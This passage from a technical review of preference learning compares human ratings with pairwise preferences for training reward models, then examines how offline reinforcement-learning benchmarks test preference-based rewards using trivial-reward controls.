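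The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about 7. Experts averaged 42 seconds per pair and 34 seconds per painting, so most of the extra time came from the number of pairs. For one expert, that meant about 7 hours of comparing or 28 minutes of rating. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. A ranking from three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half of combined work, had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from their full panel's ratings. These correlations use different reference rankings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that adding raters can be a better use of time than adding pairs. Fewer pairs might also have been enough, since the ranking stopped improving much well before 612 pairs when Zhao and colleagues tested this with a model's labels.

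In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for comparisons in a study of 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either compared three answers in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of criteria that add or deduct points. The lawyers gave 1,530 preferences and 1,539 scores. They favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time when comparing and 54.2% when scoring, counting a tie as half. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median scoring 4.73 minutes, even though a comparison involves two documents.

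The speed of the preference judgments may be a warning sign, because the answers meant to be better were usually longer and a lawyer in a hurry could pick the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore had returning lawyers judge 300 pairs in which the weaker answer had been regenerated to be longer than the better one. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance is associated with length. Removing that share would leave the preferences about 56% correct, close to the uncorrected 54% for rubric scores. Removing all of it is probably too much, because good legal work may need to be longer. The rubrics may also have been weak, since answers of different quality received the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

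Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people rate and compare how well captions fitted images. Comparisons were faster on average than ratings and produced more agreement. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators marked errors in translations shown either one at a time or side by side. They agreed more in the side-by-side setting when the translations came from the two best systems, but for the other groups of systems the result depended on the language pair.

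### When ratings and preferences disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and preferences for the same 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the pairs and chose the better answer or "equal". Four workers judged each answer and four judged each pair, giving 4,000 ratings and 2,000 preferences. The analysis combined the labels of three of the four workers.

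To turn ratings into rankings, Bansal and colleagues compared the two numbers. An answer rated 5 ranks above one rated 4, and answers with the same rating are equal. They then checked these rankings against the direct choices:

| Ranking implied by ratings | Chose "equal" | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
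| Answer 2 better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

People's ratings and preferences disagreed in 59.4% of pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did the same tasks on 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and preferences disagreed in 58%. The paper's text swaps these two disagreement rates. Most of the human disagreements involved a tie. One format had a winner and the other a tie in 45% of all pairs, while the two formats had opposite winners in only 14.2%.

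Ratings and preferences would disagree somewhat even if the format made no difference, because different people gave them. Bansal and colleagues measured how often people disagree within one format by comparing a fourth worker's preference with the combined choice of the other three. They agreed 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two was "equal". Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and preferences in the table is 63.1%. The 62.7% figure relies on a single worker's choice, which is noisier than a combined one, so the format probably has some effect. But much of the reported inconsistency could be ordinary disagreement between people.

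In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate both answers in a pair side by side, then converted the ratings into rankings. These disagreed with the rankings from separate ratings in 58% of 500 cases, even though both sets of ratings used the same seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that annotators focus on different qualities when they see two answers together. If so, seeing a competing answer may matter more than whether people respond with a number or a choice. However, the researchers did not have people rate the same answers separately a second time, so ordinary noise could explain much of the disagreement.

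The workers' written explanations give some support to the idea that people judge different qualities when rating than when comparing. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question with many rules. Workers who rated the answers checked them against the rules, and gave one answer a 4 and the other a 2. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the lower-rated one. One of them explained that it made a riddle of the task and that the other answer was "kind of boring in comparison". The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which people reward dense answers when rating and accuracy when comparing, so it is unclear which qualities each method favors.

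Combining many labels reduces the disagreement. On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores fitted to people's comparisons correlated at 0.85 with experts' direct ratings.

### Training in one format and evaluating in the other

Bansal and colleagues also tested how the feedback format affects training. They had too few human labels, so they used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They trained one reward model on ratings with a squared-error loss and another on preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model selected the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people compared that answer with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

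When people judged by choosing between two answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with one trained on preferences. When people instead rated each answer separately, training on preferences no longer had an advantage, raising the win rate by 4.3 points compared with 5.0 for training on ratings. With 553 prompts, the 5.9-point difference in the first test is about two standard errors, and the 0.7-point difference in the second is well within chance.

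The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo acted as the judge and a smaller network, RoBERTa-Large, served as the reward model:

| Reward model trained on | Win rate, judged by preferences | Win rate, judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted to preferences | 45.0% | 46.0% |

The first and last rows use the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the difference between them comes from the labels. But GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training labels and the evaluation judgments. A reward model could do well by learning GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendencies in each format, so the human evaluation is more informative, even though its effects are smaller. An experiment that compares ratings with preferences should evaluate the results in both formats, because the outcome could otherwise depend on which format was used for testing.

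### Adding preference labels to rated answers

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated two answers before comparing them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the direction and strength of the preference. Ratings and preferences agreed far more than in the study by Bansal and colleagues, but someone who has just rated two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The agreement is therefore probably higher than it would be if different people had supplied the ratings and the preferences.

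Three to five annotators labelled most pairs. Their raw preferences had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs whose remaining labels still varied widely and the 22% with an average preference near zero. Kappa rose to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. Deleting disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so the higher kappa isn't good evidence that preferences are more reliable than ratings.

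NVIDIA's team then trained reward models on each set of labels, starting from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on which answer was preferred scored 91.5, and one that also used the strength of the preference scored 92.7. To include strength, the team multiplied the loss on each pair by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

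The two weren't perfectly matched, because the rating model learned from the full HelpSteer2 dataset of about 10,000 prompts, while only 6,766 preference pairs remained for training after filtering. Each model's reported score also comes from the saved version that did best on RewardBench itself, so a difference of 0.3 points is too small to interpret. Data cleaning made a larger difference. In the best training setup, keeping the pairs with widely varying labels lowered the score by 1.0 point, and using every annotator's label instead of the three most similar lowered it by another 0.4.

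Training first on ratings and then on annotators' direct comparisons gave the best score, 93.7. When the second step instead used preferences derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than that of the model trained only on ratings. The direct comparisons therefore seem to have added information that the ratings lacked, which fits the finding that annotators often preferred one of two equally rated answers.

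DPO also worked better with the collected preferences than with the derived ones. The resulting chatbots scored 52.8% and 47.7%, respectively, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. The chatbot they started from scored higher, at 55.7%, but both did better than it on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

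Whitfill and Slocum collected preference strength in dollars because, by their theorem, the order of preferences alone can't settle trade-offs between prompts. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 items, each with a prompt and two answers. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, chose the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though they didn't actually pay. For some items, they gave the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. To adjust for labellers who name larger sums than others, the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation.

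Labellers estimated anecdotally that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. Only one person labelled each training item. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

To train on these labels, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with a squared error. In cardinal DPO, the loss for a pair with stated value $w$ is

$$\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l) - w\big)^2,$$

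where $\rho_\theta$ is the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss. On held-out items, this method's error in predicting the stated values was 56% lower than DPO's. That is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, because cardinal DPO trains on exactly this error and DPO doesn't. They also note that the stated values cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would. But Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in each choice, and it allows reward differences to vary from pair to pair in any way.

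The most direct test of trade-offs used two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave a preference and an amount for each prompt, and also judged which model was better overall. Each training method could only adjust the mixture of the two models, and it succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred overall. Cardinal DPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods gave more weight to different models in 48 cases. In 12 of these, both choices counted as correct, apparently because the labeller had no overall preference. Cardinal DPO succeeded in 32 of the other 36.

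This is good evidence that stated amounts contain useful information about trade-offs, because people judged the final result themselves. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

A second experiment replaced people with a reward model, which scored pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO received only which answer scored higher. The reward model that supplied this training signal also graded the trained chatbots, and cardinal DPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. The labels had no noise, so DPO couldn't use the frequency of mistakes to learn how far apart two answers were.

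Cardinal DPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if researchers could get only a tenth as many. That would follow only if people could state margins about as accurately as the reward model, and five labellers with 67% agreement almost certainly can't.

The third experiment trained chatbots on the real CardinalPrefs labels:

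| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ordered correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

These results fit the idea that cardinal DPO concentrates on important improvements and gives up some accuracy on style. But overall, both methods' accuracy on held-out pairs was close to chance. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO ordered 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At $\beta = 0.25$, both ordered 34% correctly, which is worse than chance.

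Whitfill and Slocum describe the improvement on Arena-Hard as almost 55% more wins. That is about ten more wins in 500 prompts, or roughly one and a half standard errors. The human labels may have helped, but this experiment is much less convincing than the one with three prompts.

### Whether preference labels are less biased

Ji and colleagues' result in favour of preference labels assumes that people distort the scale when they rate items but compare them without bias. The assumption about ratings is realistic, since the painting experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because a harsh judge and a lenient one can still agree on which painting is better.

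The assumption about preferences is harder to defend. The lawyers' choices followed length closely, although it isn't clear how much of this was a mistake. Bansal and colleagues found no such tendency with short chatbot answers, where preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Instructions can also introduce a preference, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, whose guidelines required annotators to choose the shorter of two otherwise tied answers.

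An item's position may also affect people's choices. The painting experts chose the painting labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. They may have had a habit of favouring A, or the better paintings may have happened to be labelled A more often. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also rated the second answer as more helpful by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. The second answers may have been better, but if position bias caused the difference, it affected preferences and ratings about equally.

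People's choices are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If each choice is an independent draw between the two answers, a repeat rate of 68% means that people choose their usual favourite about 80% of the time. The painting experts repeated more of their choices (78–93%), but they saw the repeated pairs within the same phase of the study.

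The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the theory makes. Preference labels remove differences in how people use a scale, and people usually agree more when they compare than when they rate. Biases that people share remain, and can even raise agreement. If every lawyer favours the longer answer, the lawyers will agree with each other and the reward model will learn to favour length. Ji and colleagues' other theorem, in which both formats have the same bias, may not be realistic either if people look for different qualities when they compare. Finding a shared bias requires deliberately changing the items, as Yang and colleagues did when they reversed which answer was longer.

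## Control tasks with simulated preference labels

In a simulated robotics task, the true reward is a known formula. For example, the hopper, a one-legged robot, earns 1 point per time step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Researchers can therefore measure how much a system loses by learning from preferences instead of from the true reward, which studies of human labels can't do because nobody knows the true reward behind a person's choice between two chatbot answers.

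Researchers usually start from a public dataset of recorded robot behaviour, most often one from the D4RL collection. They hide the rewards and cut out pairs of short segments, typically 20 or 25 steps long. A simulated labeller adds up the hidden rewards in each segment and marks the one with the higher total as preferred. The researchers then use offline reinforcement learning to train a policy from these labels, run it in the simulator, and measure its true reward. For comparison, they train the same algorithm on the same recordings with the true rewards restored.

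This design holds the behaviour and the algorithm fixed, so a difference in score comes from the reward signal. It also lets researchers choose the number of labels and the error rate. But it compares preference labels with the true reward, not with human ratings, so it doesn't show which format suits people better.

A simulated labeller also builds in strong assumptions about people. It judges by total reward, whereas Knox and colleagues found that people also consider whether the decisions were good. Any mistakes it makes are random, so it has no shared bias such as a liking for smooth movement. It can also be far more consistent than a person. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) draws labels from the Bradley–Terry model after scaling each step's reward to between −1 and 1. If one 20-step segment earns 0.1 more scaled reward per step than another, the total difference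 is 2, and the labeller picks the better segment 88% of the time. With a difference of 0.3 per step, it does so 99.8% of the time.

### Training with no reward information

A high score in such an experiment seems to show that the labels conveyed the reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked this by removing the reward information altogether. On 17 D4RL datasets, they replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies with an algorithm called Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR). They measured the loss as

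$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\,0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J_{\text{true}}$ is the score after training on true rewards, and $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst scores among the average reward, the zero reward and a policy that acts at random. The table gives 12 of the datasets. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" recordings from a mixture of medium and expert policies.

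| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| maze2d-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |
| halfcheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4% |
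| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 | 4.6% |
| halfcheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
| hopper-medium-expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 | 1.2% |
| hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0% |
| hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0.0% |
| hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0% |

On four of the five hopper datasets, the average reward did better than the true one. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept the first five datasets in the table for testing preference learning: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a kitchen robot, and a running robot acting at random (halfcheetah-random). The mazes and the traffic task are clear choices, but the other two are marginal, since the kitchen scores for true and zero rewards both round to 0.3 and halfcheetah-random barely reaches the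 threshold. Each score is an average of three training runs.

AWR's formula explains why it can do without rewards. It trains the policy $\pi$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $R_{s,a}$ is the total reward that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is the average total from state $s$, and $\beta$ is a constant. Actions with better-than-average results therefore get more weight. If every reward is zero, every weight is $e^0 = 1$, and the policy simply learns to copy the recorded actions, which is called behaviour cloning. Copying an expert gives expert performance.

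Even the average reward can contain useful information. A hopper recording ends when the robot falls. If each step earns 1 point, an action followed by 500 more steps has a return of 500, and one followed by a fall after 100 steps has a return of 100. AWR then gives more weight to the actions that kept the robot upright, which is a large part of the real task.

The result also depends on the algorithm. With Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, the score on halfcheetah-medium-replay fell from 5,602.9 with true rewards to 1,145.4 with the average reward, while AWR's score had barely fallen on the same data. Another algorithm, BEAR, scored only 18.6 on maze2d-medium with true rewards and 29.8 with the average reward, so this dataset is unsuitable as a test for BEAR, although it was one of the clearest for AWR. Researchers therefore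 need to run the trivial-reward test with the algorithm they plan to use.

### The survival instinct

Copying the recorded behaviour can't explain policies that score much higher than it does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with reversed signs. On hopper-medium, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, the recorded behaviour scored 44.3 and behaviour cloning 53.3. The ATAC algorithm scored 84.8 with true rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with reversed rewards.

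They explain this by combining two facts. The first is that offline algorithms are pessimistic: they have no evidence about what happens outside the recordings, so they treat it as bad. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le 0,$$

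where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains, $\gamma$ is a discount on later steps, and $c$ is 1 for a combination of state and action that the data lack and 0 otherwise. The constraint makes the policy stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as it runs. If $\tilde r$ is zero everywhere, this "survival instinct" is all that remains of the objective.

The recordings are also often biased towards good behaviour. Hopper recordings end at a fall, so the longest ones usually have the highest rewards. A policy must stay upright to stay within such data. Behaviour cloning does not account for the later effects of actions, because it copies the actions that led to a fall along with the rest.

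The reward matters more when the recordings lack this bias. For example, halfcheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot moves. On those datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards were usually, at best, about as good as the recorded behaviour or a policy trained to imitate it. On hopper-medium-replay, whose recordings include many different ways of staying upright, ATAC scored 101.5 with true rewards, 65.7 with zero rewards and 48.1 with reversed rewards.

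Two details of the experiment affect how to read these scores. First, for the hopper and a two-legged robot called walker2d, the wrong-reward runs left out the transitions in which the robot fell, while the main true-reward runs kept them. ATAC did about as well without them (88.1 on hopper-medium), but CQL with true rewards dropped from 85.0 to 46.3. A fair comparison must treat falls the same way in both sets of runs. Second, Li and colleagues used the true score to choose the algorithm's settings separately for each reward, so the wrong-reward policies had some indirect help from the true reward. This matters for anyone hoping to train without a reward, but it matters less when trivial rewards are used as a control, provided that the preference-based method gets the same help.

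### Datasets on which the reward matters

One remedy is to use tasks that the recordings don't demonstrate. Shin and colleagues took 1,000 recordings of a cart with a pole attached moving at random, and used preferences to train a policy to balance the pole. The pole was upright for 23 of 200 steps in the recordings and for 111 under the trained policy, an improvement that copying the random movements would not produce.

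Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets from standard tasks and checked each one with zero, random and reversed rewards. Eight of the datasets use Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their recordings come from the training history of policies that had reached a success rate of roughly 50%. The table gives the success rates of IQL, an offline algorithm, on five of these tasks and its average on all eight. The last two columns use 500 answers from a simulated labeller.

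| Task | True | Zero | Random | Reversed | Pairwise reward model | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 51.5% |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 67.2% |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 79.1% |
| sweep-into | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
| drawer-open | 100.0% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
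| Average of all eight | 86.1% | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 40.4% | 74.8% |

All eight tasks pass easily, so a high score on them does require reward information.

The ranked-list method inserts each new segment into an ordered list by comparing it with the middle segment, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Every pair in the finished list becomes a training example, which gives about 11 pairs per answer. The method also replaces $e^r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula with $r$, so the probability of preferring a segment is its reward divided by the sum of both segments' rewards.

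Much of the gap between the pairwise reward model and the true reward came from too little training and from the choice of comparisons, so the model's weak results don't show that preference labels lack the necessary information. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward models for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, using the same 500 labels, the pairwise model's average rose from 40.4% to 56.7%, and the average for ranked lists with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula rose from 45.9% to 74.6%. Ranked lists do depend on consistent answers, because one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong half of the list. But when the simulated labeller gave wrong answers at random up to 30% of the time, the ranked-list method still lost less performance than a pairwise model did.

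### Placing a result between two reference scores

The sweep-into task shows why a score needs two reference points. The pairwise reward model's 24.8% is almost a third of the 78.8% that the true reward achieves, so it might seem that the labels conveyed about a third of the useful information. But a reward of zero gives 24.7%. The share of the possible improvement that the labels achieved is

$$\frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{trivial}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{trivial}}} = \frac{24.80 - 24.73}{78.80 - 24.73} \approx 0.1\%.$$

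The same calculation gives 45% for ranked lists. Averaged over the eight tasks, the pairwise model covers 40% of the distance (61% with longer training), and ranked lists cover 85%.

Using a random policy as the lower reference point can hide the problem. Shin and colleagues score learned rewards on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. Their best method overall, which collects preferences on the pairs that its reward models disagree on, scored 93.6 on hopper-medium and 86.4 on maze2d-medium. Only the maze2d-medium result shows successful learning, even though its score is lower. On the same scale, the average reward scores 104 on hopper-medium, while neither trivial reward reaches 0 on maze2d-medium.

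The fraction becomes unstable when the two reference scores are close. With AWR on halfcheetah-medium, the true-reward score is 4,096 and the other reference score is 3,984. A policy that scored 3,950 would be within 4% of the true-reward score, but its fraction would be −31%. No preference-learning method can show much improvement on such a dataset. The fraction can also exceed 100%, because the true reward is not always the easiest to learn from. On button-press-topdown-wall, ranked lists reach 142%. It's therefore best to report all three scores, along with their variation between training runs.

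### Binary reward labels

A preference dataset can also be converted into a reward dataset without fitting a reward model. Xu and colleagues give every step in a chosen segment a reward of +1 and every step in a rejected segment −1, then run an ordinary offline algorithm. This method needs neither new comparisons nor a known link function, unlike Wang, Liu and Jin's general reduction from preferences to rewards.

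They prove that these labels are optimal when no combination of state and action appears twice in the dataset. Let $r^{+}_{i,t}$ and $r^{-}_{i,t}$ be the labels for step $t$ of the chosen and rejected segments in pair $i$. The total loss is

$$G = \sum_i F\left(\sum_t r^{+}_{i,t} - \sum_t r^{-}_{i,t}\right),$$

where $F$ is any decreasing function, such as the Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma$. Raising any label in a chosen segment increases the difference inside $F$ and so reduces the loss. Lowering any label in a rejected segment does the same. Since no step appears twice, each label can move without affecting any other, and the loss is smallest when all of them reach their limits. Xu and colleagues restrict rewards to between −1 and 1, so the limits are +1 and −1. Without that restriction, the best labels would be infinite, just as Bradley–Terry scores are for answers compared only once.

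"Optimal" here means that the reward labels fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible, not that they are close to the true reward. Two 20-step segments get totals of 20 and −20 whether the labeller found one far better or chose almost at random. A single mistaken preference reverses the reward for all 40 steps. The method can still work because offline algorithms use neural networks, which give similar states similar values. If similar states appear mostly in chosen segments, their estimated reward averages out closer to +1. Sun and colleagues' classifier for chatbot answers, which learned from wins and losses without seeing the other answer, relies on the same averaging.

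When the same state and action do appear several times, the labels average out. A step that appears in three chosen segments and one rejected segment gets

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 1}{4} = 0.5.$$

In general, a step chosen in a fraction $p$ of its comparisons gets $2p - 1$. This holds for algorithms that minimise squared error. The paper's theorems use absolute error, which would give the median, +1 when $p > 1/2$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the average is no longer optimal. It ignores the quality of the opponents, so a mediocre segment that beats three poor ones and loses to a fourth gets the same 0.5 as an excellent segment that wins three comparisons and loses one to an even better segment.

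The average also compresses large differences. If labellers compare one pair many times and prefer the better segment 60% of the time, its steps get an average of 0.2. If they prefer it 99% of the time, its steps get 0.98, about five times as much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference would be 11 times as large in the second case. The average ranks the segments correctly in both cases, but the policy could still make the wrong trade-offs.

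### Which of the datasets pass the test

Xu and colleagues compared binary labels with true rewards and with a reward model fitted to the same preferences, using nine D4RL datasets with non-overlapping segments. They did not run a trivial-reward control, but Li and colleagues ran CQL on all nine datasets. The last two columns show Li and colleagues' scores, where the trivial score is the better of the scores with zero and random rewards. Both columns exclude falls for hopper and walker2d.

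| Dataset | True reward | Binary labels | Reward model | CQL, true reward | CQL, trivial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 98.1 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 43.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 62.6 | 61.7 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 34.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 87.1 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| hopper-medium | 57.2 | 36.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 94.1 | 28.5 | 24.4 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
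| hopper-medium-expert | 97.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 60.7 |
| walker2d-medium | 80.8 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 75.4 | 34.9 | 13.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.7 | 109.9 | 90.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

None of the nine datasets passes with every algorithm tried. Only halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-replay pass with CQL, with degradation of 24% and 29% by Shin and colleagues' measure, and both fail with AWR. The walker2d scores are inconclusive because CQL learns almost nothing there with any reward when the data excludes falls. Hopper-medium-replay fails with CQL and AWR but passes with ATAC, which scored 99.4 with true rewards and 77.2 with random ones when the data excluded falls. Hopper-medium, hopper-medium-expert and halfcheetah-medium-expert fail with both CQL and AWR.

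Xu and colleagues report that binary labels often compete with true rewards. Binary labels average 99.9 on the three medium-expert datasets, against 98.9 for true rewards, but 47.9 against 78.0 on the other six. They therefore match the true reward mainly on data that contain many expert recordings, where an algorithm may need little reward information. Because the two papers' set-ups differ, we can't calculate exactly how much of the improvement binary labels achieve. On halfcheetah-medium, for example, the papers' true-reward scores are 98.1 and 57.2. A suitable control would swap "chosen" and "rejected" at random in each pair and leave everything else unchanged.

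Binary labels did better than the reward model on seven of the nine datasets, averaging 65.2 against 56.2 across all nine. Both methods use the same preferences, so the difference comes from how they use them. These results are reasonable evidence that fitting a reward model isn't always worthwhile, especially since binary labels also did better on the two datasets that pass with CQL. But Xu and colleagues offer a weak explanation for their similar results on overlapping segments. They argue that binary labels retain more information because the average difference between chosen and rejected steps is larger (1.6 to 1.9, against 0.3 to 0.4 for the reward model). Multiplying the reward model's scores by five would close that gap without adding any information.

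### Human labels on control tasks

A few studies have replaced the simulated labeller with people. Shin and colleagues asked six participants to compare segments from maze2d-medium and trained a policy on 15 labels selected from the group's combined answers. It scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for zero rewards. Their main experiment used 15 simulated labels on the same maze, and its result converts to about 122 on the same scale, so people did about as well as the simulator. This is encouraging, but the better path is easy to see in a maze with a fixed goal.

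Choi and colleagues had one author give 200 answers for each method on a new button-pressing dataset. The pairwise reward model reached a success rate of 38.0% and ranked lists reached 90.7%, so the advantage of ranked lists did not depend on a simulated labeller. However, an author who knows the task well is not a typical annotator.

In the more recent *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) used published human preferences on D4RL datasets, with 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task, and added errors by reversing some labels at random. They trained policies with IQL and also measured how well the learned score for each step correlated with the true reward. The table gives their results for Preference Transformer, an existing reward model based on Bradley–Terry.

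| Dataset (score with true reward) | Labels reversed | Score | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert (80.8) | 0% | 89.6 | −0.09 |
| | 20% | 68.1 | 0.08 |
| | 40% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| walker2d-medium-replay (77.5) | 0% | 74.4 | 0.34 |
| | 20% | 71.7 | 0.19 |
| | 40% | 61.5 | 0.04 |
| walker2d-medium-expert (107.6) | 0% | 109.7 | 0.50 |
| | 20% | 109.4 | 0.11 |
| | 40% | 93.7 | −0.14 |

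On hopper-medium-expert, a policy trained on a learned score with almost no correlation to the true reward did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. The policies' scores varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 28 and 45 points, so the apparent advantage means little. On walker2d-medium-expert, where the result is more precise, reversing a fifth of the labels cut the learned score's correlation with the true reward from 0.50 to 0.11 but left the policy's score unchanged. Human labels thus don't solve the problem that trivial rewards revealed, because the problem comes from the recordings.

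Knox and colleagues point out that a learned score may reflect each step's long-term advantage instead of its immediate reward, so a low correlation with that reward doesn't prove the score is useless.

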